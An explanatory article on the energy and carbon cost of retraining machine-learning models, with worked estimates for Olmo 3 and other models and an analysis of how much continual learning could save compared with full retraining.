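# The energy and carbon cost of retraining large machine-learning models, and what continual learning can save

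## Why deployed models are retrained and what continual learning is

Retraining means training a machine-learning model again after it has gone into use, so that it reflects newer data. Developers do this routinely because most models get worse as the world changes and no longer matches their training data. The standard method is full retraining, in which the developer starts from random settings and trains on the old and new data together. For a large model, this takes a great deal of electricity at every update. The main alternative is continual learning, in which the developer trains the existing model further on new data while trying to preserve what it has already learned. Its proponents argue that this saves energy and carbon because the model does not have to learn everything again.

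### Training and inference

Most large models are neural networks, which store what they have learned in numbers called weights, or parameters. Training starts with random weights. The computer runs a small batch of examples through the network, measures the loss, which is how far the outputs are from the right answers, and calculates a small change to each weight that would reduce it. It makes those changes and repeats the process with the next batch, thousands or millions of times. For a language model, the examples are passages of text, and the right answer is always the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

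Every token therefore passes through the network forwards, to produce a prediction, and then backwards, to work out the adjustments. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, counts the two passes together as about three times the work of the forward pass alone. A common rule of thumb follows, which *Hugging Carbon* (2026) uses to estimate the training emissions of published models:

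training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, though the usual range is 5 to 8. A model with 10 billion parameters that trains on a trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²² operations. Doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the number of operations. The energy required depends on the chips and the data centre.

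Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. The weights stay fixed and the computer runs only the forward pass, so processing a token takes about a third as much computation as in training. But a popular model may process far more tokens in use than in training, and some ways of updating a model add a little computation to each request.

### Why a deployed model falls behind

A model is trained on the assumption that the data it will process once deployed resemble the data it learned from. Drift is a change in the data over time that breaks this assumption. Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, studied models that predict disk and job failures in large computer systems. In these systems, a software update, new hardware or a change in what users run can alter the pattern that precedes a failure.

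Decay of this kind is common even when the data don't change abruptly. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four standard types of model, from linear regression to a neural network, on 32 datasets without abrupt changes, covering weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. They simulated deployment by training each model on one year of data and comparing its error after a random number of days with its error at the start. Quality declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then began to fail, while a linear model stayed accurate throughout, so data drift alone does not predict when a model will fail. The 91% figure gives little indication of how much quality declined, and the models were far smaller than today's language models.

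Some changes are more abrupt than drift. A classifier trained to sort images into ten categories cannot correctly label images from an eleventh, so its developer has to train it on the new category.

Language models go out of date because their training text stops at a knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a release date of June 9, 2026 and a training cutoff of January 2026, so the model was about five months behind at release. Anthropic warns in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that its models may lack accurate information about anything after their cutoffs. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a fact as drifted if the correct answer today differs from the correct answer on the cutoff date, as when a team has since changed coaches. By this definition, a fact can drift even if the model never learned the original answer.

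Developers can work around some of this by connecting a model to a search engine or an external memory. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts such additions as continual learning in a wider sense. These additions don't change the model's weights, though, and the energy question here concerns updates that do.

### What full retraining does about it

Full retraining deals with all of these problems. The developer adds the new data to the old, resets the weights to random values and repeats the whole of training. The new model sees all the data in mixed order, so the procedure does not favour recent data over earlier data. But if the new text is a tenth the size of the old, full retraining processes eleven times as many tokens as a run on the new text alone, and this ratio rises as the archive grows.

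*Continual Learning* (Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues, 2023) describes retraining from scratch on all data as current industry practice. It notes that large models of the time took more than 10,000 GPU-days to train, or 240,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor, the chip used for training, working for one hour). One reason companies retrain from scratch is that starting from the existing weights, called a warm start, and training on old and new data together often gives unsatisfactory results, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). In experiments on small datasets, warm-started networks have performed worse on unfamiliar data than networks trained from scratch. Whether large datasets solve the problem was still in dispute when Verwimp and colleagues wrote. Another reason is that correct labels can take time to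 obtain. In failure prediction, engineers have to investigate each incident before anyone knows the right answer, and Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues consider periodic retraining on accumulated batches more practical there than constant small updates.

### Why training on the new data alone fails

Training the existing model only on the new data would take the least computation, but it usually damages the model. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the loss on the new data, even when this worsens performance on the old data. The model then loses earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers in the 1980s hoped that the many small adjustments would mostly cancel out in their effect on old skills, but experiments in 1989 and 1990 showed that they do not.

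*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) shows the size of the effect in a small experiment. A network was trained to read handwritten digits in five rounds of two digits each, then tested on all ten digits in three versions of the task. In the easiest version, the network is given the pair that each test image comes from and only has to choose between two digits. In the middle version, it has to give one of two labels, such as even or odd, without being given the pair. This resembles drift, where the question stays the same and the inputs change. In the hardest version, it has to name the digit out of all ten, as when new classes arrive. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

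| Training method | Pair given | Two labels, pair not given | All ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pair only | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| New pair, with a penalty on changing important weights | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| New pair, mixed with 100 stored images of each earlier digit | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| All digits together | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

The 19.9% in the top row is about what a network would score if it read the last two digits perfectly and always got the other eight wrong. The same network reached 98.2% when trained on all the digits together, so it was large enough for the whole task. Training on everything seen so far is called joint training, and continual-learning studies compare their methods against it.

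The joint run in this experiment used 10,000 training steps, the same number as the five rounds combined, so extra computation does not explain its better score. But a developer who needed a working classifier after every round would have to repeat joint training each time. If each run grew with the data, from 2,000 steps to 10,000, the total would be 30,000 steps.

The gap between joint training and methods that use less computation is wider on harder data. On a set of small photographs in 100 classes, introduced ten at a time, van de Ven and colleagues measured accuracies of 7.7% for training on new classes alone, 37.6% with stored images and 49.8% for joint training. By the end, the stored images amounted to a fifth of the training set, compared with less than 2% for the digits.

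Language models forget too, though less completely. Verwimp and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Lazaridou and colleagues trained a model on news from 1969 to 2017, then updated it on text from 2018 and 2019. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, fell by 10% on the new years and rose by 5% on all the earlier ones, so the update made the model worse when every year was weighted equally.

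### The main families of methods

Replay mixes stored examples of the old data into the new training data, as in the third row of the table. The developer can store just a small fraction of the archive, because keeping a skill takes less training than acquiring it. Each replayed example still takes as much computation to process as a new one.

A second approach leaves the old data out and adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, minimises

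loss on new data + ½ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* its value before the update and Fᵢ an estimate of its importance. As the table shows, this works well when the network receives the pair and hardly at all when it must tell all ten digits apart. van de Ven and colleagues suggest a reason: a network that learns 0 against 1 and later 2 against 3 never has to compare a 1 with a 2, and protecting its old weights does not supply the missing comparison.

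Other methods freeze a large pretrained network, called the "backbone", and train only small added parts. *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) lists the usual ones: learned prompts supplied alongside the input, adapters (small extra layers), and low-rank updates, which add a compact correction to the existing weights. The frozen weights cannot drift, but *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for language models, notes that the added parts can make each request slightly slower.

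Continued pretraining is continual learning for language models. The developer resumes next-word training from an earlier saved model on newer text, usually replaying some of the old text too. Hou and colleagues cite work on models of up to 10 billion parameters in which a small share of replayed text and temporarily larger weight updates kept the loss of old knowledge close to negligible.

### The promised saving

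Cossu, Ziosi and Lomonaco (2021) made an early environmental case for continual learning in *Sustainable Artificial Intelligence through Continual Learning*. They start from the principle that a sustainable system should take in new information without a massive computation each time. A conventional model may need retraining on both old and new data whenever new information arrives. They call this retraining "unnecessary and wasteful" because the model already contains most of the knowledge. A continual learner trains only on the incoming samples, and its advantage grows as its environment changes faster.

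This argument has no energy measurements behind it, and its last step has a problem. Cossu and colleagues concede that catastrophic forgetting "may never be solved completely". Training on the incoming samples alone causes it, and the remedies add computation, since replay brings back part of the old data and penalties require extra calculations. The real saving must therefore be smaller than the ratio of new data to all data suggests, but the argument does not show how much smaller.

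Verwimp and colleagues write that successful continual learning would drastically cut the expense and carbon footprint of retraining "without sacrificing accuracy". To pass their test, it must match or beat a model trained from scratch while using fewer resources. They cite one result in which training time fell by a factor of ten at similar performance.

They also found that, of 77 continual-learning papers from four leading conferences in 2022 and 2023, all but three limited how much old data a method could store, and more than half never mentioned the cost of computation. For saving energy, limiting computation matters more than limiting storage. By one calculation they cite, storing ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, costs 66 cents a month, while training on it once costs $500. A method designed to save storage may well use extra computation to do so. *How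 Efficient Are Today's Continual Learning Algorithms?* (2023) reports that some leading methods used more computation than ordinary training on all the data.

The savings claimed for continual learning have not been measured much. Chen and colleagues still say that it drastically reduces computation compared with training from scratch. But at a research seminar in October 2025, Andrew Bagdanov of the University of Florence remarked that the field often touts energy efficiency and still lacks a systematic comparison of efficiency against accuracy, as Kanan, Mundt and colleagues report in *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*. *How green is continual learning, really?* (2024), one of the few direct attempts at measurement, compares the energy used by several methods on pretrained image models with the energy of retraining for each new task.

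Checking such a claim requires measuring how much energy the update saves and how much accuracy it loses. The energy figure should include processing replayed data and any extra computation the method needs, and should be compared with the energy used by the full retraining that the update replaces. Accuracy should be tested on both old and new data and compared with that of joint training or a fully retrained model. In the digit experiment, measuring only the computation would make training on each new pair alone look like an excellent saving.

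## Estimating the energy and carbon of one training run

Anyone who wants to know what an update saves first needs an estimate of what a full training run costs. A developer can make one by multiplying the number of GPU-hours by a few factors:

energy (kWh) = GPU-hours × average GPU power (kW) × server overhead × PUE

emissions (kg CO₂e) = energy × carbon intensity + GPU-hours × embodied emissions per GPU-hour

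GPU-hours times average power gives the electricity that the GPUs use. Server overhead adds the share used by the CPUs, memory and network equipment in the same servers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computers use, so multiplying by it adds cooling and losses in the power supply. Carbon intensity is the kilograms of CO₂ equivalent (CO₂e) that the electricity supply emits per kilowatt-hour. CO₂e counts other greenhouse gases as the amount of CO₂ that would cause the same warming. Embodied emissions come from manufacturing the hardware, and the formula assigns a small part of them to each hour of use.

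### A worked example: Olmo 3

Developers rarely publish all of these numbers. One exception is the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle that makes the open language models Olmo 3, which have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) lists the GPU-hours, energy and emissions of each stage of Olmo 3's training. The largest stage was pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model, which learned to predict the next token across 6 trillion tokens of text. This stage ran on Nvidia H100 chips in a data centre in Texas.

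| Step | Factor | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | | 1,050,287 |
| Average power per GPU | 0.649 kW | 681 MWh used by the GPUs |
| Server overhead | 1.74 | 1,186 MWh used by all the computing equipment |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1,423 MWh used by the data centre |
| Carbon intensity | 0.332 kg/kWh | 472 tonnes CO₂e from electricity |
| Embodied emissions | 0.013 kg per GPU-hour | 14 tonnes CO₂e more |

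Dividing the published energy by the other factors gives an average power of 649 watts, at the top of the 620 to 649 watt range that Morrison and colleagues report for pretraining.

GPU power is the most reliable of these factors, because the researchers metered it more than once a second. An earlier study of the institute's models, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), found that an H100 drew over 600 watts while training, against a maximum of 700, but just over 100 watts whenever the system paused to save a copy of the model. An average over the whole run therefore has to include these pauses.

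The carbon intensity comes from Austin Energy, the local electricity supplier. The data centre's operator gave a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, depending on how busy the site was, and the estimate uses 1.2.

Nobody measured the server overhead for this run. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, derived the factor of 1.74 from Nvidia's specifications for its newer GB200 systems. In those systems, servers draw 1.53 times the power of their GPUs, and network switches and other equipment outside the servers multiply this by 1.14. These figures describe a data centre at peak load, and Olmo 3 ran on older machines. Epoch AI used a factor of 2.03 for a different model trained on H100s. With that value, the Olmo 3 run would have used about 1,660 MWh, or 17% more.

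The estimate of embodied emissions is rougher still, because Nvidia had not published a figure for the H100. The researchers instead used one from a 2022 study of the language model BLOOM: 3,700 kg of CO₂e for a server with eight GPUs, or about 463 kg per GPU. They spread this over four years, or about 35,000 hours, to get 0.013 kg per GPU-hour. The calculation assumes the GPU runs around the clock. If it were idle half the time, the embodied emissions per working hour would double.

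### Estimating GPU-hours before a run

A developer who is planning a run does not yet know the GPU-hours, but can estimate them from the number of arithmetic operations, which is about 6 × parameters × tokens. The missing piece is utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves:

GPU-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600)

For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rule of thumb gives about 1.15 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the precision commonly used in training, so the run would have taken 324,000 GPU-hours at full speed. It took 1.05 million, which implies utilization of about 31%.

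Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining on the closely related H800 chip. If the Allen Institute had used that range to plan its run, it would have expected to need 0.9 to 2.2 million GPU-hours. An estimate from parameters and tokens alone can therefore be wrong by a factor of about two.

Scaling from an earlier run on the same hardware works much better. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained on the same 6 trillion tokens and used 304 MWh. The larger model has about 4.6 times as many parameters, and its pretraining used 4.7 times as much energy.

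This kind of scaling only works between runs of the same type. After pretraining, developers usually put a model through several more stages, together called post-training, to teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. In one of these stages, reinforcement learning, the model generates practice answers and the training process rewards the good ones. In Olmo 3, the GPUs that generated the answers drew about 600 watts each. The GPUs that adjusted the weights spent about three quarters of their time waiting for answers, and drew only 130 to 220 watts. Applying the pretraining figure to these GPUs would overstate their energy use by a factor of three to five.

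### Energy and carbon are separate quantities

A training run's emissions can vary greatly with its location. The table shows emissions from the 1,423 MWh Olmo 3 run at three carbon intensities. The lowest is an assumed value for a grid that relies mostly on nuclear or hydroelectric power, and the highest is Epoch AI's figure for electricity from natural gas.

| Electricity supply | Carbon intensity (kg/kWh) | From electricity (tonnes) | With embodied emissions (tonnes) |
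|---|---|---|---|
| Low-carbon grid | 0.05 | 71 | 85 |
| Austin, Texas | 0.332 | 472 | 486 |
| Natural gas | 0.49 | 697 | 711 |

Moving the run from Austin to the low-carbon grid would cut the emissions from electricity by 85% without saving any energy. A training method that halved the energy would save 711 MWh in either place, but would avoid 236 tonnes of emissions in Austin and 36 tonnes on the low-carbon grid. Readers therefore can't easily judge a claim that one method emits less carbon than another unless both methods used the same electricity supply or the researchers also report the energy in kilowatt-hours.

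Manufacturing the hardware accounts for a larger share of total emissions when the electricity is cleaner: about 3% in Austin and 16% on the low-carbon grid. The manufacturing figure is the least certain one in the calculation, so the total for a low-carbon site is less certain.

### Common errors

Published estimates often leave out a factor or replace it with a convenient assumption. The table shows how three such errors would change the result for the Olmo 3 run, excluding embodied emissions.

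| Calculation | Energy (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 1,423 | 472 |
| GPUs assumed to run at their 700-watt maximum | 1,535 | 510 |
| Servers left out | 818 | 271 |
| Full GPU power, and servers left out | 882 | 293 |
| Green certificates counted in place of the local grid | 1,423 | 0 |

Assuming that the chips draw full power raises the estimate by only 8% here, because pretraining keeps them busy. Morrison and colleagues (2025) note that Meta made this assumption in its reports on each of the first three generations of Llama models.

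Leaving out the servers matters more, because it removes over 40% of the energy. The 2025 study itself metered only the GPUs, and it described its results as a lower bound. An estimate with both errors is still 38% too low, even though the errors partly cancel out.

The last row concerns how companies account for renewable energy. A company can buy certificates for the output of a wind or solar farm, which may be far from its data centre and generate power at different times than the data centre uses it. Under market-based accounting, the company can report the electricity it bought as carbon-free. Under location-based accounting, it uses the average carbon intensity of the grid that supplies the data centre. Although supporters argue that certificates help to pay for new renewable power, they do not change which power plants supplied the training run, and they allow a company to report the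 electricity for both wasteful and efficient runs as carbon-free.

The location-based and market-based methods can give very different results. For the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Meta's 2024 model card lists 8,930 tonnes of CO₂e by the location-based method and zero by the market-based method. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) recommends the location-based method for future audits. It also recommends counting all the electricity, including what ordinary processors and cooling use, and the manufacture of the hardware.

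### Development compute

Before the final training run, which produces the released model, developers usually run a long series of experiments to compare data mixtures and tune settings, and some runs fail. The computing used for this work, including the failed runs, is called development compute. Morrison and colleagues estimate that the whole Olmo 3 project used 12.3 GWh and emitted 4,251 tonnes of CO₂e. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model accounts for about 11% of those emissions.

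| Part of the Olmo 3 project | GPU-hours (millions) | Emissions (tonnes CO₂e) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs, all models and stages | 1.49 | 647 |
| Development | 6.85 | 2,757 |
| Generating synthetic training data | 4.87 | 675 |
| Manufacturing the hardware | | 172 |

The synthetic data came from Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee with a different type of GPU, so its GPU-hours are not comparable with the others. The 675-tonne figure also appears to use the carbon intensity of Texas electricity, since the published GPU-hours and power give that total only at 0.332 kg per kilowatt-hour.

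Excluding data generation, development took 82.2% of the GPU-hours, or about 4.6 for every GPU-hour of final training, and 80.9% of the GPU energy. The share was lowest for pretraining, at 68.5%, because the final pretraining runs are so large. It was above 91% for every later stage and reached 97.5% for the stage in which the team tested data mixtures. Morrison and colleagues attribute the high overall figure to the number of stages in a modern model, each with its own settings and data to test.

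The later stages used far less energy than pretraining. Olmo 3 comes in a standard version and a reasoning version, which works through problems in long chains of text before it answers. The post-training specific to the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 98 MWh, which is 7% of what pretraining used and 17 times as much as for the standard model. Most of that energy went to generating practice answers, which averaged over 10,000 tokens.

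Development's share of total GPU-hours seems to have grown, from 41% for the earlier models in the 2025 study to 82% for Olmo 3. The 2026 paper gives the earlier share as "approximately 50% of total compute", but the 2025 study found that development emitted about half as much as the final training runs (159 tonnes against 312), which is about a third of their combined emissions.

Without server overhead, Olmo 3's total emissions would be about 2,500 tonnes, or five times the 493 tonnes emitted by the earlier family of models, which had at most 13 billion parameters. The full Olmo 3 total is more than eight times the earlier figure, but it includes server overhead, which the 2025 study of the earlier models did not count.

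Frontier companies also appear to use most of their research computing for work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research and development computing with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Final training runs made up 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. OpenAI's figure covers 2024, when it spent about $5 billion on research computing. Z.ai and MiniMax, Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026, spent $216 million and $141 million over later twelve-month periods.

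These percentages are rough. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the company's percentage would fall to about 12%. The remaining spending also includes basic research and models the companies never released, so it covers more than the development compute of any single model.

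The percentages are also shares of spending, and the shares of energy may differ. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs and waiting time. A dollar therefore buys fewer operations in experiments than in final training, so experiments' share of operations is smaller than their share of spending. Morrison and colleagues conclude the opposite from the same point, that the gap would be larger in operations. In Olmo 3, experiments' shares of GPU-hours and energy were nearly the same.

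If a new method for updating a model uses less energy in the final training run, the project's total may not fall by the same amount, because the method may need development experiments of its own.

### Published estimates for other models

The first widely cited estimates date from 2019, when Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst calculated the emissions of training several language models. Their highest figure was 284 tonnes of CO₂e, about five times the lifetime emissions of a car. That figure was for an automated search that tests thousands of network designs to find a better one, but many people later quoted it as the emissions of training a single model.

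In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, mostly at Google, which had run the search, estimated that it emitted about 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the 2019 estimate. The earlier estimate wrongly assumed that the search trained full-size models rather than small stand-ins. It also assumed older chips and an average American data centre. Patterson's team estimated that training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, used 1,287 MWh and emitted 552 tonnes.

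BLOOM is a useful comparison because it is almost the same size as GPT-3. In a 2022 study, Sasha Luccioni, Sylvain Viguier and Anne-Laure Ligozat calculated that training it on a French supercomputer used 433 MWh and emitted about 25 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. That is a third of GPT-3's energy but less than a twentieth of its carbon, mainly because French electricity comes largely from nuclear power. When they included manufacturing the equipment and the power it drew while idle, the emissions doubled to about 50 tonnes.

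Outsiders have to infer much more about the largest recent models. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as parameter counts and training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. The table gives the main figures, labelled "disclosed" if the developer published the emissions and "inferred" if someone else estimated them.

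| Model | Year | Emissions (tonnes CO₂e) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 5,184 | Inferred by Stanford HAI |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 8,930 | Disclosed by Meta; full GPU power, servers left out |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2024 | 20,400 | Disclosed by Mistral AI; includes use and manufacturing |
| DeepSeek v3 | 2024 | 597 | Inferred by Stanford HAI |
| Olmo 3 32B, pretraining | 2025 | 472 | Disclosed by Morrison and colleagues; GPU power metered |
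| Grok 3 | 2025 | 59,200 | Inferred by Stanford HAI |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 72,816 | Inferred by Stanford HAI |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 154,000 | Inferred by Epoch AI |

The disclosed figures are not directly comparable because they cover different things. Replacing Meta's assumption of full GPU power with the 649 watts measured for Olmo 3, and multiplying by the server overhead factor of 1.74, would raise the Llama figure to about 14,400 tonnes.

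The Mistral figure of 20,400 tonnes is best read as an upper limit for training, because it may also include emissions from use. Mistral AI describes it as the footprint of training the model "as of January 2025, and after 18 months of usage", but the company released Mistral Large 2 in July 2024, only six months before January 2025. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that training and use together caused 85.5% of the emissions, which does not separate the two.

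The two estimates for xAI's Grok 4 show how uncertain the inferred figures are. Epoch AI estimated that training took 246 million H100-hours, based on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague. It assumed the chips ran at three quarters of their maximum power, with a server overhead of 2.03 and a PUE of 1.2, which gives about 310 GWh. It used the carbon intensity of natural gas because xAI's data centre in Memphis ran mainly on gas turbines at the time.

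The choice of power and overhead factors matters little here. Olmo 3's factors would give 333 GWh for the same number of GPU-hours, because the chips' higher average power offsets the lower server overhead. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of GPU-hours.

Stanford HAI used a more uniform method for the 52 models it studied. It multiplied the number of chips by the length of the training run, chose the cloud provider from known partnerships, and assumed the computing took place where the developer's team was located. Its figure for Grok 4 is less than half of Epoch AI's. The difference is about equal to Epoch AI's server overhead, so the Stanford figure may leave that overhead out.

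Stanford HAI's figure of 597 tonnes for DeepSeek v3 also looks low. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported 2.788 million GPU-hours for the model. With the Olmo 3 factors, including the carbon intensity of Austin's electricity, that comes to about 1,250 tonnes, more than twice as much. China's electricity is more carbon-intensive than Austin's, so the real figure is probably even higher.

Public estimates for newer frontier models are scarce. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an Epoch AI overview updated in July 2026, still uses Grok 4 as its example of a large training run, a year after that model's release. According to the same overview, the power required to train a frontier model has been roughly doubling every year.

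## Adding up the cost of repeated retraining in industry

A developer that keeps a model current uses energy for training at every update. With full retraining, each update uses more energy than the last because the archive of old data keeps growing. Training on the new data alone uses the same amount every time. The difference between the two totals is the most energy that continual learning can save, and replay or other remedies for forgetting reduce that saving because they use energy too.

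### The cost curves

Suppose that each update brings n units of new data, and that the cost of training is proportional to the data processed. The first run processes n units, the next 2n, and so on. After K runs, full retraining has processed

n + 2n + … + Kn = nK(K + 1)/2

Training only on the new data processes n units per run, or nK over K runs. Over ten runs, full retraining processes 55n units and training on new data alone processes 10n. Over a hundred runs, the totals are 5,050n and 100n. The total for full retraining grows with the square of the number of runs, while the total for new data alone grows linearly.

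This calculation starts from nothing, but a deployed model usually has a large archive behind it. If the archive holds A units before the first update, K full retrainings process

KA + nK(K + 1)/2

Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 6 trillion tokens used 1,423 MWh of electricity, or about 237 MWh per trillion tokens. Suppose a developer updated the model five times, each time with 0.6 trillion tokens of new text.

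| Update method | Tokens processed in five updates (trillions) | Energy (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining on all text so far | 39 | 9,250 |
| Full retraining with a fixed budget of 6 trillion tokens | 30 | 7,120 |
| New text plus an equal amount of replayed old text | 6 | 1,420 |
| New text only | 3 | 710 |

The table leaves out the original run, development compute and the post-training that the developer would probably have to repeat after each update.

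In this example, processing the original text five times accounts for 30 trillion of the 39 trillion tokens, and text added since then accounts for the other 9 trillion. The cumulative tokens processed from added text would not equal those from the original text until the nineteenth update. For a model with a large archive and few updates, most of the saving therefore comes from not repeating the original run.

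With a fixed budget, the developer uses the same amount of compute for every retraining as data accumulates, either by training on a sample or by making fewer passes over the data. If each run uses B, the total over K updates is BK. This can still be more than the total for runs that grow with the data. In the experiment with handwritten digits, a developer who spent 10,000 steps on every retraining would use 50,000 over the five rounds, compared with 30,000 if each run grew with the data. The two totals would be equal after nine rounds, at 90,000 steps, and the fixed budget would use fewer steps only after that. In those later rounds, each example would also get less training than it did before.

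Replay can follow either pattern. If the developer mixes in the same amount of old data at every update, the computation per update stays constant. If the developer instead replays a tenth of the whole archive each time, it grows with the archive. The total is then 14.5n after ten updates, about one and a half times the computation for the new data alone, and 595n after a hundred, almost six times as much as the new data alone. That is still far less than the 5,050n needed to retrain on all the data at each of the hundred updates.

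### How the frequency of updates changes the total

A developer can also choose how often to update. If data arrive at a steady rate over a year and the developer divides them into K equal updates, training on new data alone processes one year's worth, whether the updates are monthly or hourly. Full retraining on all the data so far processes a total of (K + 1)/2 years' worth, so its energy use rises almost in proportion to the update frequency.

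Limiting each run to a window of recent data, such as the last 30 days, stops energy use from growing year after year. More frequent retraining still uses more energy, because each example is trained on once for every update that happens while it is in the window.

| Update interval | New data only | Last 30 days | Full retraining, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Weekly | 1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
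| Daily | 1 | 30 | 183 |
| Hourly | 1 | 720 | 4,380 |

The numbers are multiples of one year's data, and the full-retraining column assumes no archive at the start of the year. Continual learning can save the most in models that need very frequent updates. Fully retraining a large model every hour would be impractical, so a developer who needs hourly updates has to restrict the data, keep the model small or update it incrementally.

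### Retraining schedules at Facebook

In 2018, Facebook (now Meta) published an unusually detailed account of how often it trained the models behind its main services and how long each run took (Hazelwood, Bird and colleagues, *Applied Machine Learning at Facebook*).

| Service | Purpose | Retraining | Length of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Finding posts, people and events | Hourly | A few hours |
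| Sigma | Detecting spam and other anomalies | More than once a day | A few hours |
| News Feed | Ranking posts | Daily | Many hours |
| Translation | Translating posts | Weekly | Days |
| Speech recognition | Captioning videos | Weekly | Many hours |
| Lumos | Recognising the content of images | Every few months | Many hours |
| Facer | Recognising a user's friends in photos | After a set number of new photos | A few seconds |

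If a search run took a few hours and a new one began every hour, several must have been running at any time. Translation models were retrained less often, but there were more than 2,000 of them, one for each direction between two languages. If Facebook retrained all of them weekly, it would need over 100,000 runs a year.

Facer, Facebook's face-recognition system, took less computation to retrain. Facebook trained a general model on GPUs only every few years, since it was stable, and then trained a tiny model for each user in seconds on ordinary processors. Later continual-learning methods similarly freeze a backbone and train small additions.

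The schedules reflect how fast each model went stale. For advertising, a model one day old performed measurably worse than one an hour old. For offensive content, people kept finding new ways around the filters, so the company had to keep training on new examples. Hazelwood and colleagues do not say how much worse the older models performed, so it is impossible to tell whether every run justified the energy it used.

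Facebook first trained its News Feed model offline, then kept updating it online with new data while it was in use. The published "daily" schedule covers only the offline step. Comparing a continual-learning method with daily full retraining of such a system would therefore overstate the saving, because the system already relied partly on incremental updates to stay current.

The amount of data in each run also varied. For some services, adding data stopped being worthwhile after millions of rows. Others used billions of rows, or hundreds of terabytes, and only the available computing power limited them. Hazelwood and colleagues found that training sets were growing in nearly all cases. The energy used per update was therefore probably rising for services that still benefited from more data, though the schedules do not show how much of the old data each run included.

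Frequent updates also need short runs, and shortening a run can waste computing power. In one of Facebook's larger workloads, using five times as many machines made training only four times faster. The wait for a model fell from four days to one, but each model took 25% more machine time. Some of that time was on servers that would otherwise have sat idle overnight, which reduces the need to manufacture new hardware but still uses extra electricity.

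These schedules are now eight years old and mainly of historical interest. In 2018, Facebook trained the News Feed model largely on ordinary processors. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that by 2026 the algorithms that choose posts for Instagram were large transformers, the general type of neural network used for language models. Retraining such a model daily would take far more computation than retraining the 2018 models did, which makes the incremental step more valuable.

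### How often language-model developers start over

Language models have a much slower cycle, with new versions every few months, but many of these versions start from weights that the developer or someone else has already trained. A pretrained model used as a starting point is called a base model. Developers can give it more post-training, or they can first resume pretraining on additional text.

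DeepSeek's V3.1, released in 2025, is a good example because the company published the amount of extra training. DeepSeek continued pretraining its V3 model on 840 billion tokens. According to the model card, 630 billion were in passages of up to about 32,000 tokens and 209 billion in passages of up to about 128,000. The company collected additional long documents for this training to improve how the model handles them.

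OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V3.1 Base* listing gives the training total as 14.8 trillion tokens. The update processed 5.7% as many tokens as the original run if that total covers only the original run, or 6.0% if it also includes the update.

An extra 5.7% on top of V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours is about 158,000 GPU-hours. With the power and overhead factors from the Olmo 3 estimate, the original run would have used about 3,800 MWh and the extension about 210 MWh. The extension probably used somewhat more than that, because a model does more computation per token in long passages, where it compares each token with more earlier text.

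The extension saved roughly 3,600 MWh only if DeepSeek would otherwise have repeated the whole run. DeepSeek might instead have released V3 with new post-training and no extra pretraining, in which case the extension increased energy use. It is also unclear how much the extension improved the test results, because DeepSeek changed the post-training as well. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the March 2025 version of V3 solved 45.4% of problems and V3.1 without extended reasoning solved 66.0%.

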